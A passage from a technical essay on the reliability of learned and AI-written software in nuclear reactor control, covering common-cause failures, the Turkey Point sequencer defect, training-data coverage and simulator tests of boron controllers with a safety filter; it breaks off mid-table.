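Adelard notes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, can prove that the code implementing an AI algorithm has no run-time errors, such as a division by zero. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show whether the controller's decisions to move a rod are correct, because the network's program performs the same arithmetic whether the weights are good or bad. The trained model is often so complex that engineers can only test it as a "black box", by supplying inputs and looking at the outputs.

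Adelard also expects that commercial products will increasingly contain code written by language models. A plant that buys a digital sensor or a communications card may receive such code without asking for it. Static analysis works on this code as it does on any other, but suppliers don't always hand over the source code. Another difficulty for the buyer is that two products from different companies may now contain code written by the same language model.

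### What four channels buy

A common design for a protection system has four channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, and shuts the reactor down when any two of them call for it. Shutdown then fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel fails on demand with probability p = 0.001, and the failures are independent, the probability of that is

$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-9}$$

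or 4 in a billion. One channel alone would fail once in a thousand demands, so the arrangement is 250,000 times better.

If all four channels run the same program, and that program fails on one demand in a thousand, all four fail on the same demand. The system then fails with probability 0.001 per demand, and the benefit of redundancy is lost. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which redundant parts fail together because of a shared cause.

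Usually only some of a channel's failures have a shared cause. If the share is β (an unrelated use of the letter that stands for delayed neutrons in reactor physics), the system fails with probability

$$P \approx \beta p + 4\,[(1-\beta)p]^3$$

With β at 1 per cent, the first term is 0.00001, or 10 in a million, about 2,500 times the figure for independent channels. A fifth or sixth channel would shrink only the second term, which now hardly matters, so extra copies are almost useless once a shared defect dominates.

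Four copies of one neural network also fail on the same inputs. Adelard argues that, although the failures of a pre-trained AI component are systematic in principle, it is more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can characterise the inputs that cause them. That is reasonable for estimating how often one network will fail, but it would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities for several copies, because their failures are not independent.

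### The sequencers at Turkey Point

Turkey Point, in Florida, had two reactors, Units 3 and 4, with two emergency load sequencers each. In an accident, a sequencer starts the safety pumps and fans one after another so they don't overload the electrical supply. All four were programmable industrial computers with the same software, and they entered service in autumn 1991. The account in the NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995) comes from the plant's operator, Florida Power & Light.

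The sequencers tested themselves continuously. In automatic mode, each one ran through 15 simulated emergencies, about one an hour, then paused for an hour and began again. If a real emergency signal arrived, the sequencer was supposed to stop the test and start the pumps.

On November 3, 1994, Unit 3 was at full power and Unit 4 was shut down for refuelling. During a test of Unit 4's safety systems, sequencer 3A received a signal from Unit 4 and should have started an emergency injection pump three seconds later, but the pump didn't start. The sequencer had exited its self-test without raising an alarm, and its input light showed that the signal was still present.

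The fault was in a latch, a piece of logic that stays set for as long as some signal holds it. According to NRC inspection report 94-23, the latch was needed only for an accident combined with a loss of outside power. In that case, operators had to be able to reset the emergency signal without stopping pumps that were already running, and the latch allowed this by blocking certain commands. The designer mistakenly included it in the logic for accidents with outside power available too.

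Five of the simulated emergencies combined an accident with a loss of power, and in those tests the simulated signal set the latch. If a real accident signal arrived at least 15 seconds into one of these tests, while outside power was still available, the program cleared the simulated signal as it should. But the real signal, which called for the pumps to start, could also hold the latch, so the block remained in place and the pumps did not start.

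Each sequencer was therefore unreliable for about five hours in every sixteen. For four of those hours it could ignore an accident signal from its own unit, and for the fifth a signal from the other unit. Each unit's two sequencers controlled its two residual heat removal pumps, and the safety analysis for a large pipe break required one of those pumps to start automatically. How much the second sequencer protected against this defect depended on how the two test cycles lined up. If the cycles ran in step, both sequencers were blocked for a quarter of the time, as long as one alone. If the cycles were unrelated, both were blocked for one sixteenth of the time on average. If the cycles were exactly an hour apart, both sequencers would never have been blocked at once, because no two of the four tests were consecutive.

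This was a software defect, not a requirement error. In Goldberg (1995), *Reply to Notice of Violation*, the head of the company's nuclear division confirmed that the specification told the sequencer to end the test and process the real signal. The developers had tried various real signals during some tests but not all. Goldberg wrote that this testing and the extensive checking programme had given "false confidence" in the design review, and that the company had introduced a complex new technology without enough expertise to review it. Outside consultants similarly criticised the checking plan for relying almost entirely on tests, and said it should have included more analysis of the requirements and design.

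There had been two earlier chances to find the defect. In May 1994 another injection pump had failed to start after an accidental signal. Investigators could not repeat the failure and attributed it to an intermittent fault, but once they knew about the latch they could reproduce it at will on a training sequencer. The NRC had also warned plants in February 1993 about a self-test problem in another plant's sequencer, but the company's review of that notice did not address the automatic test.

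No accident occurred while the defect was present, and operators could still have started the pumps by hand. Six control-room crews practised this on a simulator. In accidents with outside power available, the slowest crew took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to start all the equipment. The company's later analysis found that a large pipe break would not damage the core if the pumps started within four minutes. However, the inspectors describe an earlier evaluation, from November 1994, which found a potential for core damage even if operators acted. The company estimated that the defect raised the yearly probability of core damage by about 2 in a million, an increase of 3.2 per cent. This estimate pessimistically assumed that all four sequencers were out of action together for a third of the time, but it also assumed that crews would perform much as they had in the simulator.

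The search for a repair uncovered two more defects. One could prevent a containment spray pump from starting automatically if a pressure signal arrived within a particular 60-millisecond window. Engineers found the other in June 1995 while checking the corrections for the first two. According to NRC's July 1995 supplement, an accident signal between 15.5 and 16 seconds after a loss of power would cause certain circuit breakers to receive commands to open and close at the same time. The breakers would then stay open, possibly on all four sequencers. The company judged the safety significance of both defects to be minimal. Still, specialists had repeatedly reviewed these small programs, which had a fixed set of inputs, and the third defect remained through more than three years of service.

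### Would different programs help?

If identical programs share their mistakes, an obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. This works best if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on them. If two versions each failed 100 of the million tests independently, they would fail the same test only 0.01 times on average, so even one joint failure would be unlikely. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed together on substantially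 more tests than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level, in a passage quoted by the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle, but limited the conclusion to the problem they had set.

Programs written with no contact between their authors can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on those, independently, a tenth of the time. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would predict that a pair fails together on 1 input in a million, but the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the predicted rate, though still a tenth of the rate for one version alone.

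Much of the later argument is about which of those two comparisons matters. Supporters of the method point out that several versions can be well worth having even when their failures are correlated. Some of them also attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics misstated what was done, and describes the work as a test of one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures. The experiment refutes independence as a general assumption, but it doesn't show that diversity is worthless. It also used only one programming problem, which can't settle how much diversity is worth in a reactor.

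The benefit of diversity is hard to measure for a real plant. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. At one failure in a billion hours, for instance, a single copy would run for an average of about 114,000 years between failures. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, call diversity the primary defence against common-cause failure, but warn that it makes systems more complex, introduces errors and may not deal with every systematic fault.

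The question has become practical again because language models write code cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If one model writes them all, there is less reason than in 1986 to expect independent failures. An ensemble of neural controllers may also share failures. Ten networks with different starting weights may produce different outputs in many situations, but if they were all trained on the simulator with the wrong iodine decay rate, they will all compensate for xenon too early, and voting will not correct the error.

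### Putting a number on shared defects

Plant risk studies need a probability of software failure, but a new program has almost no failure record from which to estimate one. Idaho National Laboratory's risk assessment framework includes a method called BAHAMAS for cases with little test data. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which assumes that software failures come from human errors during development.

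*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a hazard analysis of the control structure to find possible failures, such as a processor that doesn't send a shutdown signal. The analyst picks one and estimates its probability from the inputs set out in the paper's user guide: the tasks in each phase of development, the probability of human error in each task, and the number and quality of the reviews that might catch the error. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, combines these inputs into a failure probability. The analyst then uses β factors to divide that probability between failures of one component and failures that several share. Where plenty of test results and defect records exist, Bao and colleagues instead use ORCAS, which works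 from those data.

In a worked example with a four-division shutdown system, Zhang and colleagues estimate three probabilities for the processors that compare readings with their limits:

| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| One processor alone | 155 in a million |
| All processors in one division together | 23 in a million |
| All processors in all four divisions together | 8.5 in a million |

The total is about 187 in a million, so failures common to all divisions, at 8.5 in a million, make up roughly 4.5 per cent. For the whole shutdown system, Zhang and colleagues calculate a failure probability of only 1.27 in a million. They attribute most of it to control rods that jam mechanically and find that shared software failures matter little. Since 1.27 is less than 8.5, their model must include another way to shut the reactor down when all these processors fail. The reassuring result therefore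 depends on that other shutdown method as well as on the software.

It also depends on inputs that are hard to check, such as the chance that a particular designer misunderstands a latch or that a particular reviewer misses the mistake. According to both later Idaho reports, their results are based on limited design and testing information and are meant to demonstrate the methods. For control systems that include machine learning, Shorthill and colleagues add a separate reliability analysis, which makes sense because a list of programming tasks and reviews leaves out much of what determines a network's behaviour.

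An estimate of this kind is best read as an average over many programs that similar teams might have written. A probability of 187 in a million could describe 1,300 programs, of which 1,299 work perfectly and one, like a Turkey Point sequencer, fails to respond to its own unit's accident signal a quarter of the time. The average may help a regulator compare designs, but the operators of a given plant have only one of those programs and can't tell from the estimate which one it is.

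## Gaps in the training data

A learned controller can fail even when its requirements are correct and its code is sound, because training only makes its error small on average. This average is over the *training distribution*, the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. In imitation learning, the score is the squared error given earlier, with each situation s weighted by its share of the data, p(s).

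Rare situations hardly affect the score. If 8 of 80,000 training examples involve a stuck sensor, and the squared error on each of them is a hundred times the usual one, the average rises by about one per cent. A situation with p(s) = 0 adds nothing, so the network's output there can take any value without changing the score. In reinforcement learning, the same is true of plant states that never come up in the simulator.

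### Straight lines beyond the data

The network's behaviour in such a situation depends on how it is built. Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) uses it in boron controllers trained on a simulated pressurised water reactor. The graph of a sum of ReLU functions is made of straight pieces joined at kinks, so past the last kink the output continues in a straight line.

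Take a tiny network whose only input is t, the hours since a plant dropped from full to half power. Its output is the extra xenon to compensate for, as a percentage of the starting level. In all the training runs the plant returned to full power within four hours, so the data stop there. This network with two ReLU units fits them well:

$$f(t) = 9.5\,\max(0,\,t) - 5.5\,\max(0,\,t-2)$$

The true values below come from the xenon equation given earlier, with typical constants (at full power, neutrons burn away xenon at a rate of 0.29 per hour).

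| Hours after the reduction | True extra xenon | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 27% | 27% |
| 8 | 26% | 43% |
| 12 | 17% | 59% |

Xenon peaks after five or six hours and then falls, but nothing in the data put a kink there. At twelve hours the network compensates for about three and a half times the xenon that is really present. It compensates by removing boron, so the error pushes power up. (A practical controller also reads the reactor's power and may correct part of this.)

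A larger network would have more kinks, but training would place them between zero and four hours, where they reduce the error. Some other functions flatten out beyond the data instead of continuing in a line. They would do less damage here, but only by luck. Extrapolation does no harm when the plant's response continues the same way as the function, and the training data can't show whether it does.

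### Where reactor data run thin

Accidents and equipment faults are rare, so plant records contain few of them. A plant that logs its state every minute collects about 526,000 records a year, and an hour-long disturbance accounts for 60 of them. Adelard points out that people often rely most on the system during plant faults and sensor failures. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also says that failure data for critical equipment in service are typically rare. Laboratories can break components on purpose to collect more, but the results may lack details that only a working plant provides. For some applications, the agency thinks it unlikely that any single plant has enough relevant data. It recommends that operators share their data, which they have been reluctant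 to do.

Simulators can produce accident data on demand, but they simplify the reactor. The reactor model that Beja-Battais and colleagues use divides the core into six horizontal slices, so it can't represent a difference in power between the left and right sides, such as one caused by a single misplaced rod. Their network also takes the xenon level in each slice as an input. A simulator can supply the exact level, but at a real plant the network would receive an estimate that contains errors. Adelard notes that even the most detailed models are simplifications, and that engineers have little understanding of how small differences in the data change the trained network. It therefore expects it will be hard to build confidence in a network trained only on simulated data. The IAEA accepts artificial data for early training but prefers measurements from the plant for the final tests.

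The core also changes as it burns its fuel. In a pressurised water reactor, operators lower the boron concentration over a cycle of one to two years to compensate for the fuel used. The same dilution then removes less boron. At 1,000 parts per million of boron, replacing one per cent of the water with clean water removes 10 parts per million, but at 100 parts per million it removes only one. A network that learned its dilution volumes early in the cycle would add about a tenth of the water needed for the same effect near the end. A companion paper, *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026), acknowledges a similar limit in its tests, which vary the xenon and the power demand within one fixed plant.

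Equipment ages as well. Pumps weaken, valves slow down, sensors lose their calibration, and maintenance staff replace parts with slightly different ones. The IAEA warns that normal operation can cause this kind of drift without any fault or attack, and that the drift needs its own monitoring.

Training data may also omit unplanned changes in demand. In the training data of Beja-Battais and colleagues, demand follows a daily pattern, low at night and high in the mornings and evenings, and the controller receives it half an hour ahead. In a separate test, the grid could reverse a planned change at short notice. No training run contained such a reversal, and the networks performed far worse on the test runs when they acted alone.

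### Normal days or dangerous ones

Developers can choose how often each situation appears in the training data. Adelard notes that if the data match normal operation, good test results are evidence of good results at the plant. But such data contain few unusual events, and the network may handle those badly. Adelard suggests that over-representing dangerous events may be appropriate. A leak-monitoring system, for example, might train on many more leaks of different types than the plant will ever have.

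A network trained on data in which faults are more common than at the plant can overestimate how likely they are. Suppose a leak is present in one hour out of 10,000, and a certain pressure reading is 50 times as likely with a leak as without one. At the plant, that reading means a leak about 0.5 per cent of the time. If half the training examples are leaks, it means a leak 98 per cent of the time. A controller trained on those examples might cut power at every such reading, or about 200 times for each real leak it detects, and every cut disturbs the plant and sets off another xenon transient.

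Developers can correct the odds by giving each example a weight:

$$w(s) = \frac{p_{\text{operation}}(s)}{p_{\text{training}}(s)}$$

Each leak then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the leaks together influence the average as little as they did at the start. The extra examples still show the network a greater variety of leaks. To make it respond cautiously as well, the developers have to raise the weight again according to the harm a missed leak would do. They must therefore decide how many needless power cuts would be as bad as one missed leak, which they cannot determine by collecting more data.

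The two aims conflict less in testing, because test data don't change the network. Engineers can keep one test set that matches normal operation and another full of dangerous events, and report the results separately, since a single average over both would hide the rare failures.

### How small errors grow

A network that controls a plant affects the plant's next state, whereas one that classifies X-ray images doesn't affect which image comes next. In imitation learning, the training data come from runs by an expert controller, so they show the states that good control leads to. When the network makes a small mistake, the plant moves slightly away from those states. The network has less training data there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger.

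Some illustrative numbers show when this gets out of hand. Let d be the deviation of the axial offset from its target, in percentage points, and suppose that correct control removes a tenth of it at each step. The network's errors add 0.1 point per step. If they stay that size, then

$$d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t + 0.1$$

and the deviation settles at one point, which is harmless. Now suppose the errors grow by 0.2 points for every point of deviation, because the data thin out:

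$$d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t + 0.1 + 0.2\,d_t = 1.1\,d_t + 0.1$$

The deviation keeps growing and after 19 steps exceeds the five-point limit set by Beja-Battais and colleagues. The two networks are equally accurate on the expert's own states, where d is zero, so testing them on recorded expert data does not reveal how they differ. As distance from those states increases, one network's error grows faster than control can shrink the deviation, while the other's does not.

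Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad the result can be in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let each step cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the offset is outside its band and 0 if not. Let ε be the probability, averaged over a run, that the network acts differently from the expert in a state the expert visits. Over T steps, the network's expected total cost J is limited by

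$$J(\text{network}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The average loss can grow with T² because a longer run has more steps at which the network can make a mistake and more steps that each mistake can spoil. A two-day run in one-minute steps has T = 2,880. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε = 0.0001, the expected number of mistakes is Tε, or about 0.3. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the network would lose about 0.3 steps on average. If an early mistake ruins the rest of the run, the average loss can reach T²ε = 2,880² × 0.0001, or about 829 steps, which is nearly 14 of the 48 hours.

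This figure is an upper limit, so the actual figure may be lower. Making fewer decisions reduces the limit. A controller that decides every ten minutes, with the same error rate per decision, has a limit of about 8 steps, or 83 minutes. Quick recovery reduces it even more. If the plant is back to normal within u steps of any mistake, the limit is closer to uTε steps. With one-minute steps and recovery within three hours (u = 180), that is 52 steps. Reactors recover quickly from some mistakes, because in most designs hotter fuel lowers reactivity, but a badly timed boron change can disturb xenon for a day.

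The usual remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011. The developers let the trained network control the simulated plant and record the states it reaches. Then they ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, add the answers to the training data and train the network again. They can repeat these steps many times. The network thereby learns to recover from its own mistakes. If its error rate becomes small on the states it reaches under its own control, its total shortfall relative to the expert grows with T rather than T².

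Beja-Battais and colleagues used one round of DAgger with 100 new two-day runs for each network, which enlarged the training set from about 80,000 to 115,000 points. But the new runs used the same simulator and the same kind of demand, so they contained no sudden reversals. DAgger finds the states that a network's own errors lead to under the conditions the simulator generates. It can't supply a sensor fault or a worn valve that nobody put into the simulator. Retraining also changes the network, which may then reach states that the last round missed.

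Some power demands are so abrupt that even the expert controller of Beja-Battais and colleagues can't keep the axial offset within its limit, so DAgger has no safe action to record in those states. Developers also can't easily run DAgger on a real reactor, because the half-trained network would have to control the reactor.

### Why no data set covers everything

The networks of Beja-Battais and colleagues have 52 inputs. Fourteen describe slow quantities (iodine and xenon in each of the six slices, and two boron concentrations), eight describe fast ones such as power and rod position, and thirty give the coming half hour of demand, minute by minute. If each input could only be low, medium or high, there would be

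$$3^{52} \approx 6 \times 10^{24}$$

combinations. A simulator that checked a million of them every second would need about 200 billion years. The training set has 115,000 points, and three levels per input is already very coarse.

However, most of those combinations can't happen, because the inputs depend on each other. Demand usually changes smoothly, so a few numbers describe all thirty minutes of it. The fast quantities settle within about a second to values determined largely by the slow quantities, the demand and the control action, and xenon in one slice is related to xenon in the next. If eight independent numbers (a guess, for illustration) were enough to describe the plant, three levels of each would give only 6,561 combinations, which 115,000 well-chosen points could cover many times over. The dependence between inputs probably explains why networks with such small training sets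 imitate the expert as well as they do.

When a plant is healthy and demand is ordinary, physics rules out some combinations of sensor readings and demand changes smoothly, so developers can hope to cover normal operation quite densely in the training data. Faults and sudden changes in demand break these patterns. For example, a stuck power sensor gives a combination of readings that physics would otherwise rule out, and a sudden reversal means demand no longer changes smoothly. Developers have to think of such abnormal states one kind at a time.

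### Measuring coverage

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal such gaps. Developers often split one data set into training and test data, and Adelard points out that such a test can't identify a systematic deficiency that both parts share. If the whole set lacks xenon peaks, for example, the test can't show how the controller handles them. For the same reason, the IAEA advises against assuming anything about how a network performs outside the range of its test data. Engineers therefore also compare the training data with the states they expect at the plant.

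The simplest comparison uses ranges. A state x counts as covered if each of its inputs x_j lies between the lowest and highest values of that input among the training points x⁽ⁱ⁾:

$$\min_i x^{(i)}_j \;\le\; x_j \;\le\; \max_i x^{(i)}_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

This ignores combinations. Scale power and xenon from 0 to 1, and suppose the training data contain only steady operation, where the two rise together from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8). Soon after a sharp power reduction the plant is at (0.2, 0.8), with low power and a lot of xenon. Both numbers are within range, but no training state resembles this one. The data also allow a false shortcut. Because power and xenon always moved together, the network could have used power as a stand-in for xenon without any loss of accuracy. (Adelard has a medical example, in which a network meant to find anomalies in X-ray images learns to spot the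 name of the hospital that sent in most of the positive cases.)

The *convex hull* is stricter. It contains every weighted average of training points:

$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i\, x^{(i)}, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

In the example, the convex hull is just the line segment from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8), so it correctly excludes (0.2, 0.8). But a hull also includes any gaps within the data. If the data come from the first and last months of a fuel cycle, many states from the months between lie inside the hull even though the network never trained on them. With dozens of independent inputs, nearly every new state falls outside the hull, including harmless ones.

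Distance to the nearest training point finds holes:

$$d(x) = \min_i \left\| x - x^{(i)} \right\|$$

For (0.2, 0.8), the nearest training state is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.42. This distance depends on how the inputs are scaled, and it weights them equally. With 52 inputs, the distance is 0.72 whether every input differs by 0.1 or only one differs by 0.72, perhaps because a sensor has failed. Engineers can also compute the distance while the controller is running and use it to trigger an alarm.

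*Kernel density estimation* measures how crowded the data are around a state. It places a small hill K on each of the n training points and averages them:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_H\!\left(x - x^{(i)}\right)$$

The width H of the bell-shaped hills strongly affects how familiar a state looks. With a width of 0.4, a training point 0.42 away contributes 57 per cent of its hill's full height, so the state after the power reduction looks reasonably familiar. With a width of 0.05, the same point contributes practically nothing.

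To compare a whole training set with a whole test set, engineers can estimate a density for each, P and D, and compute the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{D(i)} + D(i) \log \frac{D(i)}{P(i)}$$

The divergence is an average, so it has the same weakness as the training score. If a plant spends 0.1 per cent of its time in a dangerous state, and that state is a hundred times rarer in the training data, the gap adds less than 0.005 to the divergence. A slight mismatch in ordinary operation could easily add more.

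*Combinatorial coverage* comes from software testing. Engineers divide each of n inputs into v levels and count how many combinations of any t inputs appear somewhere in the data:

$$C_t = \frac{\text{number of } t\text{-way combinations present}}{\binom{n}{t}\, v^t}$$

In the power and xenon example, with three levels and t = 2, the data contain three of nine pairs, so C₂ is 33 per cent. The method's great advantage is that it identifies missing combinations, such as low power with high xenon. For 52 inputs there are 11,934 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen states could contain them all. But covering every pair does not account for failures that need three or more conditions at once, and there are 596,700 combinations of three. The score also counts impossible combinations as missing and does not reflect the order of events. One data point per combination also proves little about a network.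 Adelard notes that conventional testing concentrates on boundary values because behaviour between them is predictable, whereas AI algorithms have failed far from any expected boundary.

All these measures use only the recorded inputs. If those inputs omit water temperature, as in the earlier detector example, a state can score as covered on every measure even though the network was never trained on it.

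### Two million points from one accident

In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) examined how well a coverage score predicts a neural network's errors. They used a system that advises operators and tested it on a simulator of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. In the simulated accident, one of two coolant pumps slows down and the system recommends what to do with the other. One neural network estimates the highest fuel temperature, which no sensor measures, from three sodium temperatures. Another forecasts how high that temperature will go.

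The team combined 32 speeds for the healthy pump with 32 temperatures at which it would start to speed up. This gave 1,024 simulated runs of 200 seconds each, which produced about two million data points for training and testing. In every run, the failing pump slowed to half speed in 50 seconds, so the data covered many possible responses to the malfunction but only one version of it.

Lin and colleagues first measured coverage by checking whether the settings that define each test run, such as the pump's final speed, fell within the ranges used in training. The temperature estimates were about as accurate as in training for runs inside those ranges, but the errors were much larger for runs outside them. The team then estimated densities with kernels and compared the training and test sets by the symmetric divergence. Larger divergences tended to go with larger errors, with a correlation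 of about 0.4. Lin and colleagues call this strong, but a straight-line relation with the divergence accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in the error. The correlation shows that coverage matters, but it is far too weak to predict from the divergence how wrong the network will be in a particular case. Lin and colleagues describe their assessment as a scoping exercise, with criteria that rest on their own judgement.

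When the networks had to fit the training data very closely, the errors in the temperature estimates for pump failures outside the training range exceeded the acceptance limit of 30 °C. A looser fit brought them within the limit. A developer who looked only at the training error would have picked the worse network for those conditions. Loosening the fit was not enough for the forecasting network, whose errors outside the training range exceeded 30 °C at every setting tested.

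## Tests of learned reactor controllers on conditions they were not trained on

A wrong temperature estimate does harm only if it leads to a wrong action. To find out whether it does, engineers have to let the network control a simulated plant under conditions that were not in its training data. Tests on new runs from the generator that produced the training data don't do this.

Beja-Battais and colleagues, of Paris-Saclay University and the French reactor builder Framatome, ran both kinds of test on the same networks in one of their two October 2026 papers.

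### A boron controller for a plant that follows the grid

In the simulated pressurised water reactor, a conventional rule moves the control rods to regulate the coolant temperature. The learned controller injects boric acid or clean water, a task normally done by human operators. It can inject up to 3 kilograms of acid or 10 kilograms of water per second. It has to keep the axial offset close to a reference value that depends on the power demand, and never more than five percentage points away from it.

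The expert controller, which the networks imitate, looks 30 minutes ahead and chooses three injection rates, one for each ten minutes. It solves

$$\min_{u_1,u_2,u_3} \; \sum_{k=1}^{30} \left(AO_k - AO_k^{\text{ref}}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|AO_k - AO_k^{\text{ref}}\right| \le 5\%$$

where k counts the minutes. A single search can take up to a minute on a workstation processor, and the computers in a plant are much weaker. The expert's decisions in about 260 two-day runs, plus one round of DAgger, gave each network roughly 115,000 training points.

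The team compared four designs. Two of them feed all the inputs into one block of the network, and one of these is twice as wide as the other. The other two group the inputs by how fast they change. Xenon, iodine and boron go into one block, power and rod position into a second, and the demand forecast into a third. A final block combines the results. The training loss for one of these grouped designs also includes a term that discourages the network from storing the same information twice. The team trained each design 20 times from different random seeds, for a total of 80 networks.

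### When the demand turns round

The familiar test used 500 new two-day runs from the generator that produced the training data. The unfamiliar test used 175 runs in which the grid could reverse a planned change of power with less than half an hour's notice. In an example from the shorter paper by Beja-Battais and colleagues, power is rising about 15 hours into the run when demand suddenly starts to fall. Under the network's control, the offset then falls below −5 per cent. Boron acts slowly, so whatever the controller injected for the increase in power still affects the core after the increase is cancelled.

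Both tests include only runs that the expert completed within the limit, using the same information that the network had. A safe series of commands therefore existed in every run, so the networks did not fail because the task was impossible.

The table shows the share of runs that stayed within the limit for the full 48 hours. Each figure is an average over 20 networks, and the ranges run from the worst design to the best. The *safety filter* checks each proposed command and, in this case, calls the expert when the check fails.

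| Test | Network alone | With safety filter | Commands the filter rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 familiar runs | 94–97% | at least 99.8% | 1.6% |
| 175 runs with reversals | 10–26% | about 98.5% | 3.1% |

Even under familiar demand, the networks are not reliable enough to run alone. A plant that followed this kind of demand all year would go through about 180 two-day periods and break the limit in 5 to 12 of them. When demand included reversals, the sorted designs stayed within the limit about twice as often as the others but still failed in three runs out of four. Beja-Battais and colleagues conclude that none of their networks could run alone under such demand.

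The deviations also grew larger on reversals. On familiar runs, the networks' total squared deviation was 7 to 17 per cent above the expert's. On reversals, it was 2.9 to 4.7 times the expert's, so the networks' typical deviation was roughly twice the expert's.

The differences between seeds are perhaps the most worrying result. For whichever of the two sorted designs did better on familiar runs, the 20 networks averaged 97.4 per cent on those runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On reversals they averaged 24.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Networks that performed almost identically on familiar runs thus differed widely on reversals, probably because chance differences in training determine the output where there are no training data. A developer who gets a good result from one network on reversals can't assume that the next one trained the same way will do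 as well, which matters because any repair means retraining.

Part of the drop might come from reversals being harder, not just less familiar. Where the expert only just stays inside the limit, a small imitation error is enough to cross it.

Another set of runs helps to separate the two effects. Its demands were so aggressive that even the expert broke the limit, so the runs compare how badly each controller broke it. When the demands came from the familiar generator, the networks' violations were about 1.2 to 1.4 times the expert's. When they included reversals, the violations were 10 to 24 times the expert's. Both groups of runs were too hard for the expert, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain why the networks did so much worse on reversals. However, the ratio would also rise if the expert's own violations were smaller in the second group. A cleaner experiment would train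 the networks on reversals and repeat the test, but the team did not retrain them.

In a sensitivity analysis, the networks' output depended mainly on the boron concentration and on fast-changing quantities such as power, and much less on the demand forecast. A reversal appears first in the forecast, so a network that gives the forecast little weight might react late, although the analysis was not designed to test this.

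### What the filter changed

With the filter, almost all the runs with reversals stayed within the limit, and the filter rejected only 3.1 per cent of the commands. So few corrections were probably enough because a network's errors build on one another, so a single good command at the right moment can return the plant to states the network was trained on. The number of training points implies one decision every ten minutes, or 288 in a two-day run. At that rate, the expert stepped in about nine times per run with reversals and between four and five times per familiar run.

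Even with the filter, results were worse when conditions changed. The share of runs that broke the limit rose from at most 0.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, which is two or three of the 175 runs. Control was also less accurate. Squared deviation was 5 to 9 per cent higher than the expert's on familiar runs and 14 to 26 per cent higher on reversals. The filter checks only whether a plan stays inside the limit, so it does not reject safe plans that give poor control.

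The filter's rejection rate would also have been a poor warning sign. It rose only from 1.6 to 3 per cent, while the failure rate of the unfiltered networks rose from a few per cent to between 74 and 90 per cent.

The filtered networks kept most of their speed advantage despite the extra checks. They needed about 46 seconds of computing for a simulated two-day run, compared with 312 seconds for the expert. On reversals they were still 4.8 times as fast as the expert.

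In the shorter paper, Beja-Battais and colleagues also tried using the network only to supply a first guess, from which the expert searches for the final command. Three of the four designs then stayed within the limit in all 1,000 test runs, and the fourth did so in 99.6 per cent. Computing time fell by only 16 to 18 per cent, since the expert still ran at every step. These runs came from the training distribution, so they don't show how well the arrangement works for reversals in general.

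All of this evidence comes from one simulator. The code and data are proprietary, and the team has no plan to release them, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The networks were given exact xenon levels. The filter appears to have tested its plans on the same model that stood in for the plant, so its forecasts were better than they would be at a power station. The reversals changed only the demand, so the tests included no sensor failures or stuck valves.

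The five-point limit is an operating limit meant to keep the power distribution acceptable, so a breach is not in itself an accident. At a real plant, the protection system could still shut the reactor down. The results show how often the networks lost control of the axial offset, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of fuel damage.

### Imitation error as a guide to safety

Developers cannot reliably predict such failures from the training error. In the test on familiar conditions, the networks' commands differed from the expert's by only 0.7 to 1 per cent overall, but 3 to 6 per cent of the runs still broke the limit.

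This is the main point of the shorter paper, which reports that networks with similar imitation errors differed by up to 6 percentage points in the share of runs within the limit. Its results apparently come from one trained network per design, whereas the longer paper gives averages over 20, so the two sets of results are worth comparing. Both are for familiar runs.

| Design | Error, shorter paper | Within limit | Error, average of 20 | Within limit |
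|---|---|---|---|---|
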